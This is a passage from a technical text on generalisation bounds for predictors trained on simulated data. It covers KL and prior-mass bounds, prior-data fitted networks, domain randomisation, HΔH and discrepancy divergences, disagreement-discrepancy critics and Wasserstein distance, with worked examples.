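The density ratio is more informative. Since q is at least w·p everywhere, no outcome is more than 1,024 times as probable in reality as in simulation. Multiplying a risk by 1,024 would usually give a vacuous bound too, but for at least one loss the bound depends on the logarithm of the ratio, and the natural logarithm of 1,024 is only 6.93.

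### Log loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Log loss, which Le and colleagues used for their Captcha readers, is −ln f(y|x) when a predictor gives the actual target y the probability f(y|x). Giving that target a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a probability of zero costs infinity. The unit is the nat. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over real data:

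KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(p/q)].

It is never negative and has no maximum, and it is not symmetric, because the average is over P.

As the Captcha example showed, the optimal predictor under log loss outputs the true probabilities, which are q(y|x) for simulated data and p(y|x) for real data. On real data, the excess log loss of the simulation-trained predictor is

E_P[−ln q(y|x)] − E_P[−ln p(y|x)] = E_P[ln(p(y|x)/q(y|x))],

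which is the KL divergence between the real and simulated distributions of y at each input, averaged over real inputs. Since p(x,y) = p(x)·p(y|x), the logarithm of the joint ratio is a sum, and

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P_X‖Q_X) + E_P[KL(P(y|x)‖Q(y|x))].

The input part is never negative, so the excess log loss is at most KL(P‖Q). For a perfect learner, the excess log loss equals the conditional part, whereas with total variation the conditional part only gave an upper bound.

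### The prior-mass bound

Now let the data be a sequence z₁, …, z_T, such as weekly case counts, and let the predictor give probabilities for each value after seeing the previous ones. The product of the probabilities it gives to the observed values is q(z₁, …, z_T), so its total log loss is −ln q(z₁, …, z_T). The same holds for a forecaster who knows the real process, with p in place of q. The difference between the two totals is ln(p/q) for the whole sequence, and q is at least w·p, so

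total excess log loss ≤ ln(1/w).

With w = 1/1,024, the total is at most 6.93 nats however long the sequence is, so the average over 100 steps is at most 0.069 nats per step. The steps can depend on one another in any way, and the bound holds for every sequence that can occur in reality, not only on average. Doubling the number of equally weighted worlds raises the bound by only 0.69 nats, and with a million worlds it is 13.8 nats.

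The bound is sometimes exact. Suppose each world outputs its ten settings as zeros and ones, one per step, and then repeats them. The optimal predictor assigns probability ½ to each of the first ten outputs, so its log loss is ln 2 per output, or about 6.93 in total. Those ten outputs identify the world, so it predicts all later outputs perfectly.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, find the same quantity in a model of text in which one of N language models writes each document. Once a learner has learned all N models, its remaining error per word fragment is at most ln(N)/T, where T is the length of the document. This error arises because the learner still has to work out which model is writing.

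### Converting the result to a bounded loss

For a loss between 0 and L, such as classification error, the basic bound applies to each step separately. Given the history, the excess loss at step t is at most 2L times the TV between the real and predicted distributions of the next value. Pinsker's inequality replaces that TV with √(KL_t/2), where KL_t is the divergence between the same two distributions. The values of KL_t add up to at most ln(1/w) on average over real sequences, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Therefore

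average excess loss per step ≤ L·√(2·ln(1/w)/T).

For 1,024 worlds, the bound is 0.37L over 100 steps and 0.12L over 1,000. It is vacuous for sequences of up to 13 steps. An agency with weekly data on a new pathogen would have to wait 14 weeks for the bound to become informative, and it most needs forecasts in the early weeks. More simulation does not shorten the wait, because the error comes from not yet knowing which world is the real one.

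The conversion can also give a looser bound than necessary. If the history determines the next value in the real world, the predictor's best guess is wrong only when it gave the true value a probability of at most ½, so each mistake adds at least ln 2 to its log loss. The predictor can therefore make at most ln(1/w)/ln 2 mistakes, or ten with 1,024 worlds. In the example with repeating settings, it makes five on average. The bound from Pinsker's inequality allows 37 mistakes in 100 steps.

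### When no simulated world is exactly right

Most simulators have continuous parameters, so the exact real values have prior probability zero. Reality may also follow a mechanism that the simulator lacks. One inequality covers both cases. Let M be any simulated process, or the mixture of any group of them, and let w be its total weight. Since q is at least w·m, where m is the density of M,

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1/w) + KL(P‖M).

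If M is a group, KL(P‖M) is at most the average divergence of the real process from the group's members. Suppose a simulator has ten independent, uniformly distributed parameters and matches the real outbreak almost perfectly whenever each parameter is in the right tenth of its range. Then w is 10⁻¹⁰, and the total divergence is at most about 23 nats. Spread over 112 weeks, the longest series Mantis accepts, this is 0.21 nats per week. The bound on a loss between 0 and L is then 0.64L, which is weak but still below the maximum loss of L.

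An example shows why a wide prior is usually safer. An instrument takes 100 readings of an unknown quantity θ, with normal noise of variance 1, and the simulator draws θ from a normal distribution centered at zero. The table gives the exact KL(P‖Q) for the 100 readings, which equals the optimal predictor's average total excess log loss.

| Standard deviation of the simulator's prior | Cost if θ = 2 | Cost if θ = 20 |
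|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 nats | 200 nats |
| 10 | 4.1 nats | 6.1 nats |
| 100 | 6.4 nats | 6.4 nats |

Making the prior a hundred times wider than necessary costs less than 3 nats, while a prior that is too narrow can cost hundreds.

By contrast, the divergence from a wrong mechanism grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose the sensor readings are independent, and the closest of the 1,024 worlds predicts each one with a mean that is off by 0.1 standard deviations. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so each reading contributes 0.005 nats. Divergences of independent readings add, so the total is 0.005 nats times the number of readings.

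| Readings | Finding the closest world | Error in that world | Total per reading | Bound on average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.93 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.39 L |
| 1,000 | 6.93 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.15 L |
| 10,000 | 6.93 | 50 | 0.0057 | 0.11 L |

The total KL divergence grows without limit, but the average per reading approaches 0.005 nats. Total variation compares complete sequences, so the same small error made its penalty vacuous at 182 readings. But the total KL divergence can be divided among the steps, so the bound on the average loss falls towards 0.1L.

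The inequality holds for every choice of M at once. A common world that is roughly right may give the lowest bound for a short sequence, but a rare world that is nearly exact gives a lower one once the sequence is long.

Unlike TV, KL is infinite if the simulator gives probability zero to something that happens. KL can also be large when the simulated noise is merely too small. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 1, KL is 0.32 nats per reading when the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 2, 0.81 when it has one of 0.5, and 47 when it has one of 0.1. A simulator's designers should therefore err towards too much observation noise.

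### Prior-data fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are general-purpose predictors trained on many synthetic datasets, each from a different task drawn from a prior. Each input to a PFN is a whole dataset, called the context, plus one new row whose label the network must predict. After training, the weights stay fixed, and users supply a real dataset as the context. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves that the optimal predictor for this training is the posterior predictive distribution, a Bayesian average over the tasks in the prior.

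This is the same predictor as q in the prior-mass bound, with each row treated as a step. If the prior gives the real task weight w, the excess log losses on successive labels add up to at most ln(1/w). If the real task is outside the prior, Nagler shows that, under certain conditions on the prior, the posterior predictive distribution converges to the predictions of the task in the prior closest to the real task in KL divergence as the context grows.

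That task may not predict labels best. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that KL compares inputs and labels together, so a good match on the inputs can outweigh a poor match on the labels. Suppose a simulator has two worlds, one with old patients and a drug that works, and one with young patients and a drug that does not. Real patients are old, and the drug does not work. If each patient's age favours the first world by 1 nat on average and each outcome favours the second by 0.5, the predictor assigns a higher and higher probability to the drug working as it sees more data.

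Kobialka and colleagues prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily large, but that it cannot occur if the prior draws the input distribution and the labelling rule independently. In the example, independent draws would add a world with old patients and a useless drug. Mixing two complete simulators does not make these draws independent unless the simulators share a prior for the inputs or a prior for the labelling rules. The widely used PFNs TabPFN and TabICL both mix several kinds of generator. Dependence between the input distribution and the labelling rule can be useful if real data have it too. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL to use additional unlabelled rows, and it was more accurate than a matched network without them.

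These results all describe the exact posterior predictive distribution, which a trained network only approximates. Suppose a network matches that distribution in 1,023 of 1,024 worlds but loses 5 extra nats in the other one. Its average excess log loss in simulation is about 0.005 nats, which is easy to overlook, but if that one world is the real one, the network loses the full 5 nats. This risk grows as the simulator covers more worlds, because each world gets less training. Similarly, Dudley and Eisenberg expect irrelevant mechanisms to make the simulated task harder to learn.

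Two recent papers address this gap. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates the excess log loss into parts, including those due to the network's mismatch with the posterior predictive distribution, limited context, and tasks outside the prior. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves guarantees for trained networks, but only on average over the simulated tasks. Its bounds for a misspecified model apply to a network constructed in the proof, not to a trained one.

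Convergence theorems for posterior predictive distributions don't guarantee that a PFN keeps improving on larger datasets than it saw in training. Nagler tested TabPFN, which was trained on contexts of up to 1,023 rows, on 500 simulated datasets with five input features, some with many more rows than that. The variance of its predictions kept falling in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the network only the rows closest to the new input, the bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher.

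### Simulatable processes

Wide simulators can also help a learner that receives real labels. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees one real input at a time, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then learns the true label. The simulator produces only inputs. The inputs can depend on one another in any way, but a fixed function, chosen before the inputs, must determine the labels. This requirement rules out conditional shift and noisy labels.

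The results measure regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best function in the hypothesis class. They use the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If the simulator can continue any observed history, the expected regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

√(d·T·(1 + KL(P‖Q))),

where P and Q are now distributions of input sequences. The average regret per round goes to zero as long as KL grows more slowly than T. With 1,024 equally weighted worlds, the bound is only about three times as high as with an exact simulator. The class does not have to contain the true labelling function.

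A simulator that can only produce complete runs from the beginning is much less useful. Even if it is exact, the regret can grow in proportion to T when the class doesn't contain the true function. If the class does contain it, the regret can be as low as a constant times d·(log T + KL), but the general guarantee needs about T·2^T runs, or 10³² for 100 rounds. Voitovych and colleagues prove that some problems require exponentially many runs. Their proof implies that about T/w runs are enough if the simulator includes the real process with weight w, because the density ratio is then at most 1/w. For 1,024 equally weighted worlds and 100 rounds, that is roughly 100,000 runs. Including the real process exactly, even with a small weight, is therefore a much stronger assumption than a small KL.

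As one example, Voitovych and colleagues use the linear dynamical system on which Dudley and Eisenberg tested the total variation bound. They draw a new matrix for each run, with normally distributed entries, instead of fixing one. For a state with n coordinates, the KL term in their bound then grows only like n³·log T for every real matrix within fixed limits. The limits exclude systems whose states grow exponentially, and the size of the noise must be known. Learning succeeds even when there is too little data to estimate the matrix, because the learner only has to predict labels.

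They also construct a universal simulator that covers every process a computer program can generate within a given time limit. If the shortest such program for a process has K bits, the base-2 logarithm of the density ratio is at most K + 2·log₂K plus a constant. This is a prior-mass bound in which the process has a weight of roughly 2^(−K)/K², so simpler processes have more weight. The result is mainly of theoretical interest because the regret bound for the efficient version of their algorithm contains the factor 2^K·K², which is already about 10¹² for a 30-bit program.

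### Domain randomisation in robotics

In domain randomisation, roboticists deliberately vary a simulator by drawing new values for properties such as friction, mass or the appearance of objects at the start of each training episode. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the total reward that a robot loses over H steps by training this way instead of on the real system. If there are finitely many simulated environments and any two differ clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows no faster than log³H. Without a clear difference, or with infinitely many environments that vary smoothly, it grows no faster than roughly √H. In both cases, the loss per step goes to zero as H grows.

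The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the simulated mixture and that one of the simulated environments is exactly the real one. The policy must have memory, since the robot identifies its environment from what has happened so far. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Otherwise one early mistake can be permanent and make the loss proportional to H.

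The number of environments matters far more in robotics than in forecasting. In *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) give the bound for M clearly different environments as a constant times M³·log(MH). For 1,024 environments, M³ is about a billion, whereas the forecaster's total penalty was ln M = 6.93. The robotics bound may be loose, but the problem is also harder, because a robot has to act before it knows which environment it is in, and its actions determine what it observes.

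Fickinger and colleagues fit the distribution of environments to recorded data from the real system before training, which gives an error bound up to M times lower than the bound for uniform randomisation. They assume that the real system is in the simulated family and that no other distribution over the parameters reproduces its behaviour. Neither theorem covers a robot whose joints have a kind of friction that the simulator lacks.

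## Divergences limited to what the predictors can detect

Ben-David and colleagues object that total variation distance counts differences that no predictor in the class can detect, so they replace it with a divergence that ignores those differences. This divergence can be far smaller than total variation, but the bound that uses it needs an extra term that depends on real labels.

### Disagreements between two classifiers

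For two classifiers f and g, let D_P(f,g) be the probability that they give different labels to a real input, and D_Q(f,g) the same probability for a simulated input. Ben-David and colleagues define the HΔH-divergence as

d_HΔH(P,Q) = 2·sup |D_P(f,g) − D_Q(f,g)|,

where sup means the highest value that pairs from the hypothesis class can approach. (H is their symbol for the class, called F here, and Δ stands for the symmetric difference of two sets.) Half the divergence is the most that the rate of disagreement between two members can change from simulated to real data. Disagreement is an event that depends only on the input, so half the divergence is never larger than TV(P_X,Q_X).

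In the example with 1,000 sensor readings, suppose each classifier compares the first reading with a threshold. Two classifiers disagree when the reading falls between their thresholds, and half the divergence is 0.04, the TV of a single reading, compared with 0.89 for all 1,000. But if the class contains every linear classifier of the 1,000 readings, one of them tests whether the average reading exceeds 0.05, which separates real from simulated inputs as well as any event can. The rate at which this classifier disagrees with a constant one differs by 0.89 between real and simulated data, so half the divergence is also 0.89. Large classes are attractive when simulated data is easy to generate, but with them the divergence loses much of its advantage over TV.

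To turn the divergence into a bound, let g* be the classifier in F with the lowest sum of real and simulated risk, and call that sum λ. If f gives the wrong label, then either g* is wrong as well or the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error, and the proof uses it twice:

1. R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g*) + D_P(f,g*), by the triangle inequality on real data.
2. D_P(f,g*) ≤ D_Q(f,g*) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q), by the definition of the divergence.
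3. D_Q(f,g*) ≤ R_Q(f) + R_Q(g*), by the triangle inequality on simulated data.

Combining the three gives

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + ½·d_HΔH(P,Q) + λ.

### What makes λ large

The divergence compares only inputs, so any error in the simulator's labels enters the bound through λ. Suppose the real and simulated inputs have the same distribution, but their labels differ on 15 percent of inputs. Every classifier is wrong about either the real or the simulated label on those inputs, so λ is at least 0.15.

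Class misspecification and noise also raise λ, which is never smaller than the lowest real risk in the class plus the lowest simulated risk. If the simulator is perfect and the best classifier in the class errs on 10 percent of cases, λ is 0.2 and the bound for that classifier is 0.3, three times its true risk.

This can make the bound looser than the total variation (TV) bound. In the one-input example where the TV bound was nearly exact, the divergence is zero because there is only one input. The classifier with the lowest combined error predicts 0, so λ = 0.4 + 0.501 = 0.901. The trained classifier has a simulated risk of 0.499, so the bound on its real risk is 0.499 + 0 + 0.901 = 1.4, while the TV bound gives the exact value of 0.6.

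The divergence can be zero and λ large even when the simulator's labelling rule is correct. Suppose X-rays show a spot that is bright in half of the images in each dataset and dark in the rest. The spot indicates disease if it is bright in an ordinary image or dark in an image with inverted colours. The simulator makes only ordinary images, and all real images are inverted. If the classifiers can read only the spot's brightness, the divergence is zero, because brightness has the same distribution in both datasets. But a classifier that is right on every simulated image is wrong on every real one, and a constant classifier is wrong on half of the images in each dataset, so λ is 1.

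If the class also contains every classifier that can detect the inversion, λ falls to 0, because one of them follows the full rule. But a classifier that outputs 1 only for inverted images disagrees with a constant 0 on all real images and no simulated ones, so half the divergence rises from 0 to 1. The divergence replaces λ as the large term, and the bound is vacuous with either class.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal λ

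*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the real and simulated inputs look almost the same. Simulated points, all labelled 0, alternate with real points, all labelled 1, at equal distances along a line. The classifiers output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any two of them disagree on an interval, which contains nearly equal numbers of simulated and real points. With 1,000 points of each kind, half the divergence is 0.001 and λ is 0.999.

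If the real labels are all 0 instead, λ is 0, although the simulated data and the real inputs are unchanged. So no calculation that uses only those data can determine whether λ is 0 or 0.999. Nor can any learning method that uses only those data guarantee a real risk below ½, because any classifier's real risks under the two possible labellings add up to 1.

The paper also proves that a small λ is not enough if the divergence is large. Together, the two results mean that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. A user without real labels has to assume that λ is small. People can label both renderings and real photographs correctly, so this assumption may be reasonable for rendered photographs, provided the hypothesis class contains a classifier that can do the same. The assumption is harder to defend for an epidemic simulator, because nobody knows whether the same rule would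 forecast both real and simulated outbreaks well.

### The discrepancy distance

Disagreement between classifiers is an event, but two regression predictors usually differ a little at almost every input. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore measure disagreement with the loss itself. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P,Q) = sup |E_P[ℓ(f(x), g(x))] − E_Q[ℓ(f(x), g(x))]|,

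again over all pairs in F. For classification error, it equals half the HΔH-divergence. For linear predictors without an intercept, under squared error, it depends only on the average products of pairs of input features. Two very different input distributions have a discrepancy of zero if those averages are equal.

Mansour and colleagues also replace λ. Let g_P be the best predictor in the class for real data and g_Q the best for simulated data. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

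R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g_P) + E_Q[ℓ(f, g_Q)] + disc(P,Q) + E_Q[ℓ(g_Q, g_P)].

Absolute error meets these conditions, but squared error does not. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

For the perfect simulator with 10 percent unavoidable error, the new bound for the best classifier is 0.1, which is its exact error, while the older bound was 0.3. In the one-input example, g_P and g_Q always disagree, so the new bound is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, no better than before. Neither bound is always smaller. Computing the last term of the new bound also requires real labels, because they determine g_P.

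For kernel methods such as kernel ridge regression under squared error, the paper compares a predictor trained on simulated examples with one trained on real ones. At every input, their losses differ by at most a constant times √(disc/μ), where disc measures how much the two samples differ and μ is the weight of the penalty on complicated functions. The result assumes that the class contains the real labelling function and that the simulator labels its own inputs correctly. A stronger penalty makes the two predictors more alike but may make both less accurate.

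Mansour and colleagues weight simulated examples without estimating a density ratio, by choosing the weights that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted examples and the unlabelled real inputs. For threshold classifiers on a line, the weight of each simulated example is the fraction of real inputs that lie between it and the next simulated example. If many real inputs fall in a gap between simulated ones, no choice of weights can make the discrepancy small.

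In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues show that such weights can either lower or raise a classifier's error on real data. In one version of their example, simulated inputs are uniform on [0,1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Real inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, and classifiers again output 1 below a threshold. Unweighted training sets the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10 percent of simulated inputs but predicts 0 for every real input. Weighted training concentrates on inputs above 0.9 and predicts 1 for them. Weighting therefore lowers the real error from 1 to 0 if the real labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0. λ is at most 0.2 in both cases, and distinguishing between them requires real labels.

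### Classifiers trained on generated images

The HΔH-divergence is particularly uninformative for images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), because a flexible classifier can often separate them perfectly from real photographs. If the class contains such a classifier and a constant one, half the divergence is 1. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *G2R Bound*, avoid the search over all pairs. The proof of the HΔH bound uses the divergence only for the pair f and g*, so they replace half the divergence with the difference for that pair:

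R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + |D_P(f,g*) − D_Q(f,g*)| + λ.

This bound is never larger than the original. Chang and colleagues estimate it by training another network on labelled real and synthetic images together and using that network in place of g*. Someone with those real labels could test f on real images directly, so the bound is more useful for diagnosing an error than for predicting one.

The new bound was tested on three image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of objects), with each classifier trained on 50,000 GAN images. When the GAN was trained for longer, the classifiers' error on real images fell and so did the bound, which was never below the measured error. An estimate based on the HΔH-divergence did not follow the error, because a network could still tell real images from generated ones.

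A further experiment varied how strongly the GAN's training rewarded images that match their labels. A stronger reward also lowered the error on real data, but this time the bound improved because of a smaller λ, not a smaller difference in disagreement. When real labels are available, the bound can therefore help show whether a generator's images or its labels need more work.

### f-divergences and localisation

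An f-divergence is the average over simulated data of a convex function of the density ratio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one example. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) defines versions of these divergences that measure only disagreements with the trained classifier. It also corrects an error in the theory of *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, which used an absolute value that can make the discrepancy larger than the f-divergence it is meant to approximate.

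For classification error, their KL version has a simple form. Take any other classifier g in the class and write a = D_P(f,g) and b = D_Q(f,g). The KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b is

kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The discrepancy K(f) is the highest value of kl(a‖b) that any g in the class can approach. It is never larger than the full KL divergence between real and simulated inputs, and Wang and Mao prove that

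R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + √(2·K(f)) + λ.

The square root makes this bound loose. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference in disagreement, a − b, is at most √(K(f)/2), which is half the penalty, so using the difference directly would give a tighter bound.

Localisation removes the square root. It considers only rivals g whose simulated risk is at most some limit r. If f also has a low simulated risk, the two rarely disagree in simulation, and a version of the inequality without the square root becomes useful. One choice of its constants gives

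D_P(f,g) ≤ 0.8·K_r(f) + 2·D_Q(f,g),

where K_r(f) is the discrepancy over the remaining rivals. Suppose that the rival with the largest kl disagrees with f on 0.1 percent of simulated inputs and 1 percent of real ones. Then K_r(f) is 0.014. The square-root formula limits their real disagreement to 0.17, while the localised one limits it to 0.013, close to the true 0.01.

The plain difference a − b would still be exact in this example if both distributions were known. Wang and Mao's bound improves the rate of estimation. When r and the simulated risk of f are close to zero, the bound's main sampling errors shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

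Lowering r excludes more classifiers and reduces the discrepancy, but it can also exclude g*. If it does, the bound has to use the lowest combined error among the remaining classifiers, which may be higher than λ. Noisy labels also limit how low r can be. If no classifier has a simulated risk below 10 percent, r must be at least 10 percent, and even at that value two permitted classifiers may disagree on up to 20 percent of simulated inputs.

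*Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) states that local discrepancies cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, where real inputs have no labels. A simulator's user can at least check whether a competing predictor's risk on simulated data is below r. But the smallest combined error still depends on real labels, so the localised bound has the same unknown term as the original bound.

Wang and Mao also used their discrepancies as the penalty in feature matching. Their method averaged 70.2 percent accuracy on a benchmark of everyday objects in four visual styles, compared with 68.5 percent for the method in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*. On a smaller set of office objects, it averaged 90.1 percent, compared with 89.5 percent. These results support the training method, but they don't show how close the bounds are to the actual error.

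### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about a single trained classifier. They start from an identity. If one function y* gives the correct label for every real and simulated input, then the risks of f are its rates of disagreement with y*, so

R_P(f) = R_Q(f) + [D_P(f,y*) − D_Q(f,y*)].

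The bracket is the disagreement discrepancy between f and y*. It is unknown, because y* is unknown on real inputs. But the same quantity is easy to compute for any other classifier g, since D_P(f,g) requires only real inputs and the outputs of two classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore search for a g, called the critic, with the largest discrepancy they can find:

1. Take the internal features of the trained network f, or its logits, which are the scores it gives each label before converting them to probabilities.
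2. Train a linear critic on them with two losses. One rewards giving the same label as f on simulated inputs, and the other rewards giving a different label on unlabelled real inputs.
3. Repeat the search with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add that discrepancy to the simulated error of f, together with a term for sampling error.

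The central assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*. With N held-out simulated examples and m unlabelled real inputs, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_P(f) ≤ sample average of R_Q(f) + sample discrepancy of the critic + √((N + 4m)·ln(1/δ)/(2Nm)).

With unlimited simulations and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.05 for 1,000 real inputs. For 68 inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, it is at least 0.18.

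Apart from the sampling term, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, which is why the title includes "almost". The argument for it is that the critic is trained to choose labels that make f fail, while the true labels are not chosen that way. If every simple labelling rule that agrees with the simulated labels implies a low real error, Rosenfeld and Garg consider a low error more likely than a complicated true rule.

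The critic avoids two sources of looseness in the HΔH-divergence. It must disagree with f rather than with an arbitrary classifier, and it must agree with f as much as possible on simulated inputs. A classifier that separates simulated from real inputs makes the HΔH bound vacuous, but it affects the bound based on the critic only if it leads to a critic that disagrees with f on real inputs.

### How often the critic's bound held

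Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, with shifts such as new hospitals, later satellite photographs and corrupted images. In one benchmark, VisDA, the training images are synthetic renderings of objects and the test images are real. They compared their bound with methods that predict the real error from the network's confidence, without a guarantee. Thresholded confidence, for example, counts the real inputs on which confidence falls below a level chosen on the training distribution.

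The table shows how often each method's figure was at least as high as the true error, and the average distance between the two. It lists networks trained with adversarial feature matching separately.

| Method | Valid, other training | Average gap | Valid, feature matching | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.15 | 75.0% | 0.09 |
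| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.08 | 41.7% | 0.06 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 0.07 | 18.3% | 0.08 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 0.07 | 18.3% | 0.08 |

With the logits and without feature matching, a network with a true error of 0.20 would typically get a bound of about 0.35, which is loose but informative and rarely too low. The bounds remained below 1 even where accuracy dropped by as much as 70 percent. The confidence methods were closer on average but underestimated the error in most cases.

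The method fails with feature matching because training the features not to reveal whether an input is real or simulated also prevents linear critics from achieving a large discrepancy. A critic with a large discrepancy disagrees with f much more often on real inputs than on simulated ones, so its disagreement could be used to guess that an input is real. Without such a critic, the network may still be wrong on real data, but the method can't detect the errors.

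Of the 11 benchmarks, only VisDA tests a move from synthetic to real data, and the published averages combine all of them, so the evidence for users of simulators is limited. The bound also requires simulated and real data to share one labelling function, which is a serious restriction. If a simulator produces exactly the right inputs with wrong labels, every critic disagrees with f equally often in simulation and in reality, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound wrongly implies that the real error is no higher than the simulated one.

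A linear critic can lead to an underestimate of real error even when the simulator's labelling rule is correct. In the example of X-rays with inverted colours, suppose the critic's only features are the brightness of the spot and whether the image is inverted. The trained classifier labels a bright spot as disease, so it is wrong on every real image. A linear critic that agrees with the classifier on all ordinary images can differ from it on at most half of the inverted ones. The discrepancy is therefore 0.5, and so is the bound, although the classifier's real error is 1. A critic that could use the combination of the two features would detect the full discrepancy.

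### A fault in the critic's training loss

Counts of agreements and disagreements do not change smoothly with a critic's parameters, so gradient-based training needs smooth substitutes, called surrogate losses. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that the surrogate loss in Rosenfeld and Garg's method can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two labels, even with infinite data and a critic that can represent any function.

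The critic maximises the discrepancy by disagreeing with f wherever the density ratio w is above 1, meaning that the input is more common in reality than in simulation. With K labels, however, the surrogate rewards disagreement only where w exceeds (2K − 2)/K. This threshold has the correct value of 1 for two labels, but it is 1.8 for ten labels and approaches 2 as K grows.

Suppose there are ten labels and some group of inputs makes up 60 percent of real data and 40 percent of simulated data, so w is 1.5 on that group. The best critic disagrees with f on the group and reaches a discrepancy of 0.2. The critic that minimises the surrogate agrees with f everywhere and reaches 0. If f is wrong on the whole group and right elsewhere, its error is 0.4 on simulated data and 0.6 on real data, but the bound computed with the second critic is only 0.4. A poor search for the critic can therefore put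 the computed bound below the real error.

Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for the real inputs, −ln(1 − c), where c is the probability that the critic assigns to the label chosen by f. This loss penalises probability on that label without specifying how to divide the rest among the other labels. They prove that combining it with the usual loss on simulated inputs leads to the largest discrepancy for any number of labels, again given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

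In a repeat of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of cases. It also brought the share of false bounds closer to δ for most values of δ, but for small values the share exceeded δ with both losses. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had not checked networks trained with adversarial feature matching, which the repeat included.

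Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the real images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. They compared three losses on eight of the datasets, and the new one gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5 percent of cases with no altered images and in all cases with half the images altered. But a better loss improves only the search within a given class of critics. The X-ray example has two labels, so the old and new losses are equivalent, and no linear critic can raise the bound above 0.5.

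## Wasserstein and kernel distances

Total variation and density ratios do not depend on how far apart two inputs are, which is why TV stayed at 1 for two parallel planes however close together they were. A distance between distributions that takes nearness into account can be small when the planes are close, and it bounds the error of predictors whose loss changes slowly between nearby inputs.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example. Real inputs are points (0, t) and simulated inputs are points (ε, t), with t uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the two kinds of input lie on parallel line segments a distance ε apart. The segments share no points, however small ε is, so TV is again 1, the KL divergence is infinite and no density ratio exists. The example becomes a prediction task if the label on both segments is 1 when t is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

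### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, is the least average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P. A plan for moving it is a joint distribution π of a real pair z = (x, y) and a simulated pair z′ = (x′, y′), in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. With d for the distance between two pairs,

W1(P,Q) = inf_π E_π[d(z, z′)].

*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2018) defines the distance between two labeled examples as the distance between their inputs, plus 1 if their labels differ. In the example, the optimal transport plan moves every simulated point straight across to the other segment. Each point keeps its label and moves a distance ε, the smallest distance between the segments, so W1 = ε.

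Suppose that the loss of a predictor f is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it differs between two pairs by at most K times their distance. Then for any plan π,

R_P(f) − R_Q(f) = E_π[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x′), y′)] ≤ K·E_π[d(z, z′)].

This holds for the cheapest plan too, and also with P and Q swapped, so

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ K·W1(P,Q).

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, K·W1 is the largest difference between the two averages that any K-Lipschitz function can have, so no smaller penalty would be valid for all such functions. The total variation bound is a special case (*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2022). If any two different pairs are a distance of 1 apart, W1 equals TV, and every loss between 0 and L is L-Lipschitz.

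For excess risk the penalty doubles, as it did with TV, and the competitor's loss must be K-Lipschitz as well.

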